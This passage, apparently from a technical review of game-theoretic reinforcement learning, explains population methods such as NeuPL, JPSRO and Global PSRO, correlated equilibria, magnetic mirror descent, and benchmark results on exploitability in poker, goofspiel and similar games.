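The same 2024 paper proposes a method, NeuPL-JPSRO, that doesn't need full support. It builds on Joint PSRO, or JPSRO, which *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (2021) introduced to extend PSRO to games with any number of players, whose interests may partly agree. NeuPL-JPSRO stores JPSRO's policies in one conditional network, but it adds them in rounds instead of training them all at once. Each round has these steps:

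1. Save a frozen copy of the network.
2. For each player, train a new policy against the frozen copy's policies, using the latest equilibrium mixture. The new policy has its own decision layers but reuses the shared encoder and memory.
3. Train the shared network to imitate the new policy whenever it receives a new label. Researchers call this distillation.
4. Train the shared network to behave like the frozen copy whenever it receives an old label. This is the regularisation step.
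5. Update the payoff table and find its equilibrium. Stop if no player's new policy gained more than a small amount, ε.

Steps 2 to 4 run together. Each label is a list of numbers that starts out random and is trained along with the network, whereas NeuPL's labels list the probability that a policy faces each opponent.

In the direction game, the frozen copy fixes what player 2 does after all three announcements, including the two it has never encountered. A player 1 policy that learns to exploit "middle" therefore faces the same player 2 behaviour for the whole round. Regularisation then preserves player 2's behaviour in the live network, from which the next frozen copy is made.

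Liu and colleagues prove that NeuPL-JPSRO converges if distillation and regularisation are exact in every situation. Under that condition, the method does exactly what JPSRO does, and JPSRO is known to converge. Like JPSRO, it also needs accurate best responses.

A real network matches its targets only approximately, and only in situations that come up in its games. After the first round, the method therefore trains new responses in at most half of the games. In the others, the players only rehearse existing policies, and some of these games use mixtures from earlier rounds. An old policy can still drift in a situation that no game reaches, but the next round's learner will face the new frozen copy, including any drift, and that copy won't change while it learns.

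Working in rounds also requires deciding when a policy is finished, a decision that NeuPL had removed. Liu and colleagues end a round when the estimated payoff of the distilled policy is within 0.001 of the payoff of the policy it imitates. This criterion checks the imitation but not whether the original is a best response, so a policy stuck on a plateau could pass.

### A traffic light as an equilibrium

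In games with more than two players, or where the players' interests partly agree, NeuPL-JPSRO is designed to find a coarse correlated equilibrium instead of a Nash equilibrium. Liu and colleagues explain the idea with two drivers who reach a junction together. If both go, they crash and each loses 10. If only one goes, that driver earns 1 and the other earns 0. If both wait, both earn 0.

In a Nash equilibrium the drivers choose independently. In one equilibrium, the first always goes and the second always waits, so they earn 1 and 0. In another, each goes with probability 1/11. Going then earns 10/11 × 1 − 1/11 × 10 = 0, the same as waiting, so neither driver gains by changing. But on average both earn nothing, and they crash once in every 121 meetings.

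A traffic light that gives each driver green half the time does better, because nobody crashes and each driver earns 1/2 on average. A driver who ignored the light and always went would crash half the time, for an average of (1 − 10)/2 = −4.5. One who always waited would earn 0. Neither driver gains by ignoring the light, so following it is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

In general, a signal chooses a combination of strategies, one for each player, with certain probabilities. Player p's incentive to ignore it is:

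gain(p) = the maximum, over all fixed strategies a′, of the average of (p's payoff from a′ − p's payoff from following the signal)

A player's gain is how much their expected payoff would rise if they switched from following the signal to their best fixed strategy while everyone else followed the signal, or 0 if switching would not help. The signal is a coarse correlated equilibrium if every player's gain is 0, and the sum of the gains measures how far it is from being one. "Coarse" means that players choose between following the signal and a fixed alternative before they see it. In a stricter version, they can also decide after seeing it.

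Every Nash equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium in which the signal chooses each player's strategy independently. In two-player zero-sum games, every coarse correlated equilibrium also yields a Nash equilibrium. Suppose player 1 earns v on average when both players follow the signal. Player 1 can't earn more than v on average by playing a fixed strategy against player 2's choices, and player 2 can't hold player 1 below v by playing a fixed strategy against player 1's choices. If each player now chooses independently, with the same probabilities as under the signal, neither can gain by switching, so they are at a Nash equilibrium.

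The guarantee is weaker with more players. No player can gain by leaving the arrangement while the rest follow it, but two players who change their plans together might both gain. Players also need a shared signal, which they may not have when they meet strangers.

The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the method will reach. "The first driver always goes and the second always waits" also satisfies the definition, as the traffic light does, although the second driver would much prefer the light. Liu and colleagues accept this limitation because a linear program can find a coarse correlated equilibrium, whereas exact Nash equilibria are intractable to compute in general once there are more than two players. But the program still requires the whole payoff table, which grows quickly with the number of players.

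### When a bigger population plays worse

All these theorems describe populations that have finished growing. In large games, researchers usually stop earlier, and the convergence proof does not guarantee that an unfinished population is better than a smaller one. In the weighted game of rock-paper-scissors, for example, the exploitability of PSRO's mixture doubles from 1 to 2 when scissors joins a population that started with paper. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows the same doubling in another game of three strategies, and in longer games of that type the increase can be arbitrarily large.

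This happens because the solver uses only the results between paper and scissors, so it plays scissors every time. If it took rock into account, it would play paper and scissors equally often and lose at most 1/2 a game.

McAleer and colleagues' remedy, anytime double oracle, computes the least exploitable mixture of each player's population. For each player, it solves a game in which that player may use only the population's strategies while the opponent may use any strategy. It then adds a best response to each mixture. The exploitability of these mixtures is the population exploitability, so it can't rise as the population grows. When neither player has a new best response, the two mixtures form a Nash equilibrium of the full game. The algorithm reaches this point in at most as many rounds as the game has strategies.

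Solving a game against every possible opponent is impossible at the scale of StarCraft, so Anytime PSRO uses a trained opponent instead. While the opponent learns to beat the mixture, a "no-regret" algorithm shifts the mixture's probability towards the policies that do well against that opponent. Regret is how much more total reward the best single policy in the population would have received than the changing mixture did. Under a no-regret algorithm, the average regret per update shrinks towards zero.

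McAleer, Lanier and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Optimal Policy Population Growth in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, prove a limit on how much exploitability can rise when the opponent is an exact best response at every step. If the search for the mixture of strategies leaves an error of at most ε in each round, exploitability rises by at most 2ε from one round to the next. The guarantee does not apply without exact best responses.

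A method can be guaranteed never to get worse and still improve slowly. In a large version of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibrium uses every strategy equally, any method that adds one deterministic strategy at a time has to add them all to reach it. McAleer and colleagues therefore also propose Self-Play PSRO, which adds a randomised policy in each round. The ideal addition would be the equilibrium itself, but finding it is as hard as solving the game. The method instead adds a rough substitute, the average over time of a policy that trains against the opponent's current best response. This addition is sometimes useless and can even raise exploitability slightly.

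### The winning strategy can come last

Zhang and colleagues proved in 2026 that PSRO can be slow with any solver that uses only the payoffs inside the population. For any such solver, any starting strategy and any number N, there is a symmetric zero-sum game with N strategies in which PSRO, even with exact best responses, either never reaches an equilibrium or reaches one only after adding every strategy.

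A game with 100 numbered strategies shows how this can happen with a Nash solver. Each strategy up to 99 beats the one just before it by 1 and all earlier ones by 1/2. Strategy 100 beats strategy 99 by 1 and all the others by 0.9. Playing strategy 100 every time is the equilibrium, since it beats everything else.

PSRO starts with strategy 1. The best response is strategy 2, which earns 1, while strategy 100 earns only 0.9. Strategy 2 beats strategy 1, so the solver puts all its probability on strategy 2, and the best response to that is strategy 3. Each round adds the next strategy in the same way, so strategy 100 joins the population in round 99.

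Population exploitability is 0.9 after round 1 and still 0.9 after round 98, because strategy 100 wins at least 0.9 a game against any mixture of the others. The population's own results look like steady progress, since every new policy beats all the earlier ones. Removing strategy 100 from the game wouldn't change the payoff table during those rounds, so a solver that uses only the table can't detect that strategy.

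This game contains no cycles either, since the higher number always wins. The failure comes from what the solver can see.

A solver that gave every policy equal probability would find strategy 100 in round 2, because strategy 100 earns 0.9 against an even mixture of strategies 1 and 2, while strategy 3 earns only 0.75. The theorem also covers that solver, but with a different game. Zhang and colleagues build the game around the solver. At each step, they take the solver's mixture and add a new strategy that is the best response to it, beats every earlier strategy, and was not the best response to any earlier mixture. The last strategy added beats all the others, and the solver reaches it last. If the solver's mixtures make it impossible to add such a strategy, PSRO is already stuck. For example, a solver that always chose the first policy would train the same response forever.

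Zhang and colleagues' theorem applies directly to NeuPL because it covers exactly the solvers that Liu and colleagues' convergence proof requires, those that compute each row of the graph as a fixed function of the payoffs among earlier policies. The two results are compatible, since NeuPL with a Nash solver reaches an equilibrium if it has enough policies, though in the worst case it needs as many policies as the game has strategies. In the 100-strategy game, a NeuPL population limited to eight policies would end with strategies 1 to 8 and lose 0.9 per game to strategy 100.

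Games built to slow down a particular solver may be nothing like the games people play, and Zhang and colleagues don't prove that poker or Go has this structure. The theorem does show that no solver of this type is fast on every game. A second theorem shows that slowness depends on the solver as well as the game. For every such solver, there are slow games that a different solver would finish in at most S + 2 rounds, where S is the number of strategies the equilibrium uses. The faster solver would need to know the payoffs of the full game, so nobody could use it in practice.

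### Judging an addition by what stays exposed

Since the payoff table can't reveal an outside threat, Zhang and colleagues choose each new policy by a measure that looks outside the population:

next policy = the response π that gives the lowest PE(Π with π added)

Here PE is population exploitability, and π can be a best response to any mixture of the current population Π. There are too many mixtures to try, so Global PSRO, the practical method, trains responses to K of them. One mixture comes from an ordinary solver and the rest are random. As described earlier, the method then tests each response with an opponent from outside the population and adds the best response, along with the opponent from its test.

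In the 100-strategy game, the method would finish in one round if it used exact best responses. The population starts with only strategy 1, so every candidate is strategy 2. To score the pair, the method looks for their least exploitable mixture. An even mixture is one of several that qualify, and the best response to it is strategy 100, which joins the population as the test opponent.

Global PSRO corrects the score in case the test opponent is undertrained:

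score = estimated PE with π added + (1 − p) × shortfall

Here p is the probability the test mixture gives to the new policy. The shortfall is the estimated PE of the old population minus what the test opponent earns against the old population's mixture. Suppose the old population's estimate is 0.9 but the test opponent earns only 0.5 against its mixture. The opponent then fails to exploit 0.4 of a weakness the method has already found. If the new mixture rarely uses the new policy, with p = 0.1, that weakness should remain, so the correction adds (1 − 0.1) × 0.4 = 0.36 to the score.

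Zhang and colleagues prove two guarantees, both for exact best responses. The first is that the method reaches an equilibrium in a finite number of rounds if the ordinary solver would do so on its own. This requires that the solver's mixture always be among the K mixtures considered, and that its response be chosen in any tie for the lowest score. The tie-breaking rule makes the method fall back on the ordinary solver's choice whenever no candidate improves the population. Without it, the method might keep choosing policies it already has.

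The second guarantee concerns speed, and it covers only games built like those in the slow-growth theorem. If one mixture comes from a Nash solver and the other K − 1 are random, the expected number of added policies is at most:

2 + 2S / (1 − (1 − c)^(K − 1)), or N − 1 if that is smaller

The constant c, which depends on the game, is a lower bound on the chance that a random mixture leads to a given missing part of the equilibrium. Suppose the equilibrium is a single strategy, as in the 100-strategy game, and K = 9. If c is 0.1, the limit is about 5.5 policies instead of 99. If c is 0.001, the formula gives 253, so the limit is 99 again and the guarantee is no better than adding every strategy. The theorem allows c to be that small, and Zhang and colleagues give no limit on the number of rounds for games in general beyond the number of strategies.

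The proofs also cover only two-player zero-sum games. In games with more players or partly shared interests, population exploitability lacks the structure that allows it to be estimated by training one mixture against one opponent. Zhang and colleagues leave finding a replacement to future work.

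## Small games where weakness can be measured exactly

The convergence proofs assume perfect best responses, which a trained network rarely achieves. Experiments are needed to see how close real populations come to an equilibrium, and the clearest ones use games small enough for a computer to find the perfect counter to any policy. Four such games come up repeatedly:

- In Kuhn poker, each player gets one card from a deck of three, and there is one round of betting.
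- In Leduc poker, the deck has six cards, and a shared card turns up between two rounds of betting.
- In goofspiel, both players hold the same set of numbered cards and bid them one at a time for a series of prizes.
- In liar's dice, players roll in secret and take turns making bolder claims about everyone's dice until one of them calls "liar".

To measure a network's weakness exactly, researchers record its move probabilities in every situation where it might have to act, as *NashDreamer* describes. They then work backwards from the end of the game to find the opponent's best move at each point. The amount of computation grows with the number of information states, the situations a player can tell apart, and Leduc poker has only 936 of them.

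### Answering any mixture in goofspiel

Liu and colleagues tested simplex-NeuPL, the version of NeuPL that also trains against random mixtures, on five-card goofspiel. The prizes are worth 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 and come up in that order. Players see who won each prize but not what the opponent bid. Even this small game contains cycles, including one among three ways of bidding.

| | Prize 5 | Prize 4 | Prize 3 | Prize 2 | Prize 1 |
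|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the prize | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Give up the 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Give up the 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

Giving up the 5 beats matching by 10 points to 5, because it loses the largest prize but wins the other four. Giving up the 4 beats giving up the 5 by 11 to 4, but loses to matching by 9 to 6.

The population started from a policy that bids at random. The best response to random bidding is to match the prize, and the second policy learned to do that. The third learned to give up the 5, which is the best response to matching.

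Liu and colleagues trained up to eight policies and then drew random mixtures of them, ranging from mixtures dominated by one policy to nearly even ones. They compared four players against each mixture:

- a perfect best response, which they calculated exactly
- the informed policy, whose label is the true mixture
- the uninformed policy, whose label is always the even mixture
- the population's equilibrium mixture

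The informed policy earned almost as much as the perfect best response. The uninformed policy earned much less, about the same as the equilibrium mixture. The gap narrowed as the mixtures became more even, because knowing the true mixture then helps less.

This is good evidence that one network can learn a response to every mixture of its own policies, including mixtures it never trained on. But every opponent came from the population, so it doesn't show how the network would do against opponents from outside it. Liu and colleagues could have calculated how much a perfect opponent would win against the equilibrium mixture, but they did not report it. In their 2024 paper, they acknowledge that the earlier NeuPL work had not shown convergence to an equilibrium in games where this could be checked.

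A small added network could predict the opponent's policy from the memory almost as well as an exact calculation. Before the first bid, its predictions reproduced the label. With each prize, they gave more weight to the true opponent, and the uninformed policy's predictions quickly caught up with the informed policy's.

The uninformed policy still earned less, probably because it identified its opponent too late. The first two prizes are worth 9 of the 15 points, and a player has to bid for them with little or no evidence about the opponent. Liu and colleagues point out that every bid in goofspiel directly affects the result, so a player can't watch the opponent before committing.

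### Six games against an exact method

Liu and colleagues gave NeuPL-JPSRO, the version that trains in rounds and freezes old policies, a stricter test. They ran it on six games from OpenSpiel, a public library of research games. Four were five-card goofspiel, Leduc poker, and two- and three-player Kuhn poker. The other two were Sheriff, in which a smuggler tries to bribe an inspector, and a trading game in which two partners have to communicate to agree on a swap.

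The comparison method was JPSRO without learning, in which a program calculated every best response and payoff exactly. Liu and colleagues ran each method five times per game and, after each round, calculated exactly how much the players could gain by deviating from the equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, a gain near zero means no strategy outside the population beats its mixture by much.

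Both methods approached an equilibrium in all six games in a similar number of rounds. In some games the network held as many as 64 policies per player, compared with eight in the goofspiel test of simplex-NeuPL. In a few runs, policies changed after the network had learned them, despite the training step meant to prevent this.

These results show that sharing one network need not stop a population from covering a game's cycles. They do not show that NeuPL-JPSRO needs less computation in games of this size, because the comparison counts rounds, and each round of NeuPL-JPSRO involves many training games while exact JPSRO only requires a calculation. In larger games the exact calculation is infeasible, so the learned version is the practical one.

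In Leduc poker, the learned version was ahead for about the first 20 rounds, even though its best responses were only approximate. Liu and colleagues explain this with ordinary rock-paper-scissors. Suppose the population contains only "always rock". The exact best response is "always paper", which loses 1 a game to scissors. An approximate response might play paper 80% of the time and the other two moves 10% each. Against scissors, it loses 80% of games and wins 10%, for an average loss of 0.7 a game. In both cases the solver puts all its probability on the new policy, so the approximate response leaves the population less exploitable at that stage. The example shows a possible cause, but Liu and colleagues did not test whether it explains the lead in Leduc poker.

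The experiment also confirmed that the method may settle on a poor equilibrium. In Sheriff and the trading game, where players can do well together, neither method reached the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. Earlier published results for JPSRO were different, which Liu and colleagues traced to how the software broke ties. When several moves were equally good, OpenSpiel's standard solver always picked the first, which happened to help the players coordinate. Liu and colleagues' solver mixed evenly among such moves, so the players lost this help.

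The trading game needed a different initial policy for a similar reason. Messages make no difference to a partner who acts at random and ignores them, so a best response to that partner never learns to communicate. Liu and colleagues therefore started the other five games with a random policy, but not this one.

### A comparison at equal numbers of game steps

Neither of these tests compared NeuPL with ordinary PSRO given the same amount of training. Zhang and colleagues made that comparison while evaluating Global PSRO, which chooses new policies by testing the enlarged population against an opponent from outside it. They had an interest in Global PSRO doing well, but no stake in whether NeuPL beat PSRO.

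The experiments used Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, liar's dice with one three-sided die per player, and five-card and 13-card goofspiel. All methods had the same budget of game steps, including those spent filling in payoff tables or testing candidates. In 13-card goofspiel, each PSRO training run took 2.4 million steps, so the budget of 153.6 million covered at most 64 runs. Global PSRO trained 16 candidate responses in one conditional network, using no more steps for all 16 than a single PSRO run.

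The table shows estimated population exploitability in 13-card goofspiel at three budgets, averaged over four runs. Lower is better. The AlphaRank solver favours the policies that players would keep returning to if they repeatedly switched to something better. Projected replicator dynamics (PRD), a solver from Lanctot and colleagues, gives every policy a minimum probability. PSD-PSRO, a method from Yao and colleagues, rewards new behaviour.

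| Method | 19.2 million steps | 115.2 million | 153.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global PSRO | 0.305 ± 0.062 | 0.079 ± 0.067 | 0.046 ± 0.016 |
| NeuPL, AlphaRank | 0.244 ± 0.011 | 0.187 ± 0.021 | 0.132 ± 0.041 |
| NeuPL, Nash | 0.337 ± 0.035 | 0.162 ± 0.042 | 0.142 ± 0.042 |
| NeuPL, uniform | 0.390 ± 0.078 | 0.215 ± 0.010 | 0.170 ± 0.004 |
| NeuPL, PRD | 0.563 ± 0.043 | 0.372 ± 0.033 | 0.334 ± 0.015 |
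| PSRO, AlphaRank | 0.459 ± 0.060 | 0.162 ± 0.065 | 0.178 ± 0.054 |
| PSRO, Nash | 0.579 ± 0.086 | 0.206 ± 0.016 | 0.193 ± 0.044 |
| PSRO, uniform | 0.500 ± 0.048 | 0.200 ± 0.044 | 0.230 ± 0.001 |
| PSRO, PRD | 0.667 ± 0.046 | 0.449 ± 0.064 | 0.366 ± 0.013 |
| Anytime PSRO | 0.404 ± 0.048 | 0.183 ± 0.058 | 0.191 ± 0.061 |
| PSD-PSRO, uniform | 0.554 ± 0.048 | 0.239 ± 0.018 | 0.149 ± 0.021 |
| PSD-PSRO, AlphaRank | 0.599 ± 0.010 | 0.220 ± 0.006 | 0.160 ± 0.006 |
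| PSD-PSRO, Nash | 0.670 ± 0.007 | 0.282 ± 0.044 | 0.211 ± 0.028 |
| PSD-PSRO, PRD | 0.739 ± 0.054 | 0.437 ± 0.011 | 0.309 ± 0.001 |

By default, OpenSpiel scores a win as 1 and a loss as −1. Ignoring draws, a value of 0.142 means the outside opponent won about 57% of its games against the mixture that did best against it, and 0.046 means about 52%.

NeuPL had a clear advantage over PSRO early on. With a Nash solver and 19.2 million steps, it scored 0.337 against PSRO's 0.579 (lower is better), a gap several times larger than the differences between runs. This is consistent with shared skills reducing the training needed, since PSRO had enough steps to train only eight networks, each from scratch.

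NeuPL's advantage over PSRO shrank as the budget grew. Zhang and colleagues report results at eight budgets, and NeuPL stayed ahead at all of them with the Nash and PRD solvers. With AlphaRank, PSRO overtook it at 96 million steps (0.170 against 0.183) and was still ahead at 115.2 million, where it also led with the uniform solver. NeuPL led with every solver at the last two budgets.

Its final lead over PSRO with a Nash solver, 0.142 against 0.193, is less certain than it looks. The paper calls the figures after the ± signs variances, but four non-negative numbers that average 0.079 can't have a variance of 0.067. They are probably standard deviations. If so, the lead is only slightly larger than the usual difference between two runs of the same method.

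The measurement is also noisy. Adding a policy can't raise PSRO's true population exploitability, yet the estimate for PSRO with the uniform solver rose from 0.200 to 0.254 between 115.2 and 134.4 million steps. That rise is as large as NeuPL's final lead. The estimate can be too low if the trained opponent fails to exploit a weakness, and too high if the search doesn't find the best mixture.

Global PSRO's final lead is more convincing. It finished at 0.046, well below NeuPL's best result of 0.132, and it beat every other method at all budgets except the smallest, where NeuPL with AlphaRank did better. NeuPL and Global PSRO each share a network across their strategies, so sharing can't explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of Global PSRO in the smaller games. Performance dropped most when it chose among the candidates at random and when it trained only the ordinary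 solver's candidate. Replacing the estimated scores with exact ones helped only a little.

Rewarding diversity gave mixed results. At 19.2 million steps, PSD-PSRO was worse than plain PSRO with all four solvers. By the end, it was better with three of them and slightly worse with the Nash solver, at 0.211 against 0.193. Adding a diversity reward to Global PSRO helped most in Leduc poker, while the gains in other games were small or inconsistent.

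The benefits of these refinements also depend on game size. In Kuhn poker, PSRO with a Nash solver slightly outperformed Global PSRO. Zhang and colleagues expected this because a few policies soon cover nearly everything in such a small game.

### How regularisation stops the cycling

All of these methods assume that self-play needs a population to keep it from going in circles. Magnetic mirror descent, which Sokota and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps a single self-playing policy and changes how it learns. At each update, it chooses the policy π that maximises:

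(average value of π's moves) − α × D(π, magnet) − (1/η) × D(π, current policy)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two policies are the same and grows as they become more different. The magnet is a reference policy, and in the simplest version it plays every move equally often. The second term pulls the policy towards the magnet with strength α. The third keeps each update small, and a smaller η means a smaller step.

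Ordinary rock-paper-scissors shows why the pull matters. Suppose the policy is slightly off the even mixture and η is 0.1. With no magnet, the policy circles the even mixture about once every 109 updates, and the error grows by about 20% with each circuit. With α = 0.05, the policy spirals inwards, and the error shrinks by about 30% with each circuit.

The limit on step size also matters. With η = 1 and the same magnet, the error would grow by about 10% at every update, because each step would overshoot by more than the magnet pulls back. REINFORCE has no term that limits the size of its updates, which may help explain why a bonus for randomness did not stop the drift in the earlier REINFORCE test.

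In games where the equilibrium doesn't play every action equally often, the magnet makes the policy settle away from the equilibrium, where an opponent can exploit it. In the weighted game, a magnet with α = 0.2 makes the policy settle at about 0.29 rock, 0.49 paper and 0.22 scissors instead of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. An opponent who always plays paper then wins 0.065 per game on average. With α = 0.05 the policy settles closer to the equilibrium, and the opponent wins only 0.017. Lowering α reduces this weakness, but a magnet that is too weak may fail to stop the cycling.

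*Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) describes two ways around this trade-off. A method can gradually weaken the magnet or slowly move it toward the learner's own policy, and according to the paper, either approach eventually leads to a Nash equilibrium. Ataraxos, a program for the board game Stratego, used the first approach.

Researchers have also begun to prove that such methods work when players hold hidden information. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu and colleagues, 2025), by a different group from NeuPL's, contains the first proof that a self-play method of this type approaches the regularised equilibrium. "Best-iterate" means the guarantee covers the best policy reached during training, which may not be the last. Kalogiannis and Farina (2025) proved convergence for another such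 method in *Policy Gradient Methods Converge Globally in Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games*.

### Seven thousand training runs

Magnetic mirror descent belongs to the family of policy gradient methods, which make moves more likely when they lead to higher rewards. According to MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists*, researchers had long assumed that in games with hidden information, methods built on game theory would clearly beat general-purpose ones like these. Rudolph and colleagues suspected that the general-purpose methods had been run with poor settings. Popular software libraries set the bonus for randomness, which acts much like a magnet pulling toward uniform play, between 0 and 0.01. Rudolph and colleagues found that values between 0.05 and 0.2 worked best.

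Their test used five games that are much larger than Leduc poker but still allow exact measurement. One was liar's dice with two five-sided dice per player. The others were phantom tic-tac-toe, dark hex and an "abrupt" version of each. Hex is a game of connecting opposite sides of a board, and in all four of these games players can't see each other's moves. A player who tries to take an occupied cell learns that it is taken, then chooses again in the ordinary versions or loses the turn in the abrupt ones. All four use boards with nine cells. According to *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this is the largest size at which exact measurement of abrupt dark hex is practical.

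Rudolph and colleagues wrote software that represents these games about 1,000 times more compactly than a full tree of positions, and it measures a policy in under two minutes. They compared seven methods:

- Three policy gradient methods: magnetic mirror descent and two widely used algorithms, PPO and PPG.
- PSRO.
- NFSP, which trains a network to imitate the average of its past best responses, as in fictitious play.
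- ESCHER, a neural version of counterfactual regret minimisation, which adjusts each decision according to how much better the alternatives would have done.
- R-NaD, another regularised method, whose magnet moves during training.

Rudolph and colleagues tested 50 combinations of settings for each method in each game, with three runs per combination. They then ran the best five combinations ten more times each, so that a lucky first run could not decide the result. The first stage had 5,250 runs and the second had 1,750, each lasting 10 million game steps.

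The three policy gradient methods were the strongest overall and roughly equal to one another. R-NaD and NFSP matched them in a few cases but usually did worse, and ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game. PSRO mostly failed, although some of its runs found an equilibrium in dark hex. Games between the trained policies gave similar results.

The next table shows how exploitable PSRO's policies were across the 50 combinations. The worst possible value is 1, where a perfect opponent wins every game from either side. The first PSRO figure is the 10th percentile and the second is the median. The last column shows fictitious play with perfect best responses after 512 rounds.

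| Game | Information states | PSRO, best tenth | PSRO, median | Exact fictitious play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 6.0 million | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 23.3 million | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.29 |
| Dark hex | 6.1 million | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Abrupt dark hex | 27.3 million | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.19 |

For comparison, magnetic mirror descent scored around 0.14 in phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in abrupt dark hex when Rudolph and colleagues checked their implementation. Both figures come from approximate best responses, so the true values may be higher, but the gap is very large.

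The results for exact fictitious play suggest that poor training is only part of the problem for population methods. After 512 rounds in abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe, it still had an exploitability of 0.29 even with perfect responses, while the best exact methods reached about 0.0005. A neural population would have to train a new policy in every round. Dark hex is the exception because the first player has a fixed plan that always wins and so doesn't need to mix strategies.

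PSRO also had little training in this test, with between 125 and 8,000 games for each best response. When Rudolph and colleagues allowed up to 160,000 games, the results got worse, possibly because the fixed budget then covered fewer policies. Zhang and colleagues' 13-card goofspiel runs had about 15 times as many steps in total. Rudolph and colleagues' early experiments suggested that all the methods would keep improving beyond 10 million steps, so the ranking could change with longer training.

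Rudolph and colleagues, who published the paper at ICLR in 2026, also stress other limits. Four of the five games are similar, and they tested only the original version of PSRO, although dozens of variants exist. They tuned only numerical settings, and better values may lie outside the ranges they tried. They describe their claim about policy gradient methods as a hypothesis that their results support but do not establish.

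### What later studies found

Several later papers build on this work. *EMAgnet* (2026) treats PPO self-play with an even magnet as a strong baseline and proposes a magnet that follows a running average of the network's weights. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) uses both versions as its starting point. *NashPG* (2025) refines the magnet in stages and uses Rudolph and colleagues' software to measure exploitability in two of its games. NashPG's exploitability was similar to or lower than that of earlier methods that learn directly from play.

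*Does a Toehold Make a Bidder Bolder?* (2026), a study of corporate takeovers, tested several methods on a three-round auction with about 6,655 states, running each five times. PPG in self-play reached an exploitability of 0.0007, which is very close to equilibrium. PPO averaged 0.031, with run-to-run variation of about the same size. A basic policy gradient method stalled near 0.37, so not every method in the family does as well as PPG and PPO. NFSP did not converge within the budget.

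In *GARIP* (2026), magnetic mirror descent with default settings had an exploitability of 0.54 in Kuhn poker, while fictitious play with exact best responses reached 0.043. In Leduc poker, magnetic mirror descent scored 0.55, against 0.116 for counterfactual regret minimisation. The paper's own method, which uses a moving reference policy, scored 0.076 in Kuhn poker and 0.074 in Leduc poker. *GARIP* notes that R-NaD, which also did poorly, would probably improve a lot with tuning. The same may be true of magnetic mirror descent. Regularised self-play is simpler than a population, but its regularisation strength and step size still have to suit the game.

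Rudolph and colleagues did not test NeuPL, simplex-NeuPL or Global PSRO, and Zhang and colleagues compared Global PSRO only with other population methods. Liar's dice is the only game both studies used, and their versions differed greatly in size. Zhang and colleagues found that a shared network can reach a given exploitability in far fewer steps than separate networks, so PSRO's poor results don't show that NeuPL would have done as badly.

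## Larger simulated games tested with trained opponents

Researchers can measure exploitability exactly in games with tens of millions of information states, but not in games where players move around a map, see only part of it and act hundreds of times per match. In those games, they have to train opponents and see who wins, either by training a new attacker against a finished population or by having two separately trained populations play each other. Liu and colleagues used both methods to test NeuPL.

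### From three strategies to bluffing

Most of the evidence comes from running-with-scissors, a two-player video game in which players collect rock, paper and scissors from a map and then compare what they hold. Neither player can see the other's inventory. Both start with equal amounts of the three resources and earn nothing until the match ends. Some areas of the map always contain the same resource, while others contain a random one.

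Liu and colleagues gave the population a fixed first policy that favoured rock. Early in training, the first three policies specialised in rock, paper and scissors. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors the population would be complete at that point, because no strategy beats an even mixture of the three. In the video game, a specialist leaves evidence of its strategy as it plays, such as missing rocks. Policy 4 learned to look for this evidence before deciding what to collect, and after about 680,000 updates to the network it was beating the mixture of specialists.

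The solver then put all its probability on policy 4, so policy 5 trained only against this scout and learned to deceive it. Because a scout relies on what it sees, a player could, for example, take rocks in plain view and then collect scissors, which beat the paper that the scout gathers in response.

Liu and colleagues also got a scouting policy and a deceptive one when they trained simplex-NeuPL on this game. The 12 PSRO populations they trained for comparison with NeuPL all contained the cycle of specialists, and most contained a policy that reliably beat the mixture of the three specialists. Scouting therefore seems to be a feature of the game that several training methods can discover.

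### Why the population stopped at twelve

Liu and colleagues ran NeuPL four times with different limits on the number of policies, and compared the resulting populations by relative population performance. Populations with more policies were harder to exploit, but raising the limit above eight made little difference. A higher limit didn't slow learning, so setting it too high does little harm. The number of distinct policies levelled off at 12, even when the limit allowed more.

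Each new policy trains to beat the equilibrium mixture of the earlier ones, and the population stops growing when a new policy fails to do so. Liu and colleagues suggest that reliable counters become harder to find after about 12 rounds. There may be none left, or the learner may have failed to find one. They say that the final number of policies depends on the capacity of the network and the strength of the learning algorithm as well as on the game. They ran each limit only once, so another run might have stopped at a different number.

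### Twelve PSRO populations

Liu and colleagues then compared a NeuPL population of up to eight policies with four versions of PSRO. Each PSRO population also had eight policies and started with the same fixed policy, so it needed seven training runs.

| PSRO version | Updates per policy | Total updates | New policies start from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 100,000 | 700,000 | random weights |
| Long | 200,000 | 1.4 million | random weights |
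| Short, continued | 100,000 | 700,000 | the previous policy |
| Long, continued | 200,000 | 1.4 million | the previous policy |

The researchers trained three populations with each version. NeuPL's relative population performance was positive against all four versions, including those given twice as many updates. Its advantage grew as it went from five to eight distinct policies.

An outside population could therefore exploit a weakness in the PSRO populations. The score doesn't show how NeuPL would do against other outside populations, since populations can beat one another in a cycle.

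Neither training longer nor starting each policy from the previous one made PSRO populations much harder to exploit. Both changes seemed to produce richer cycles among a population's own policies, but this extra variety gave little protection against opponents from outside the population.

The comparison has a statistical weakness because a single NeuPL population played all 12 PSRO populations. If that NeuPL run was unusually good, all 12 results would make NeuPL look better than they should. Each experiment finished within two days on one TPU chip, a processor designed for machine learning, so training several NeuPL populations should have been feasible.

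Liu and colleagues also varied two of NeuPL's settings, the share of evaluation games and the time between recalculations of the graph. The results held up reasonably well over a wide range, which shows that NeuPL is not very sensitive to these settings. The test adds little evidence that NeuPL beats PSRO in general, because the researchers judged every setting against the same PSRO population.

### When a stronger attacker finds the weakness

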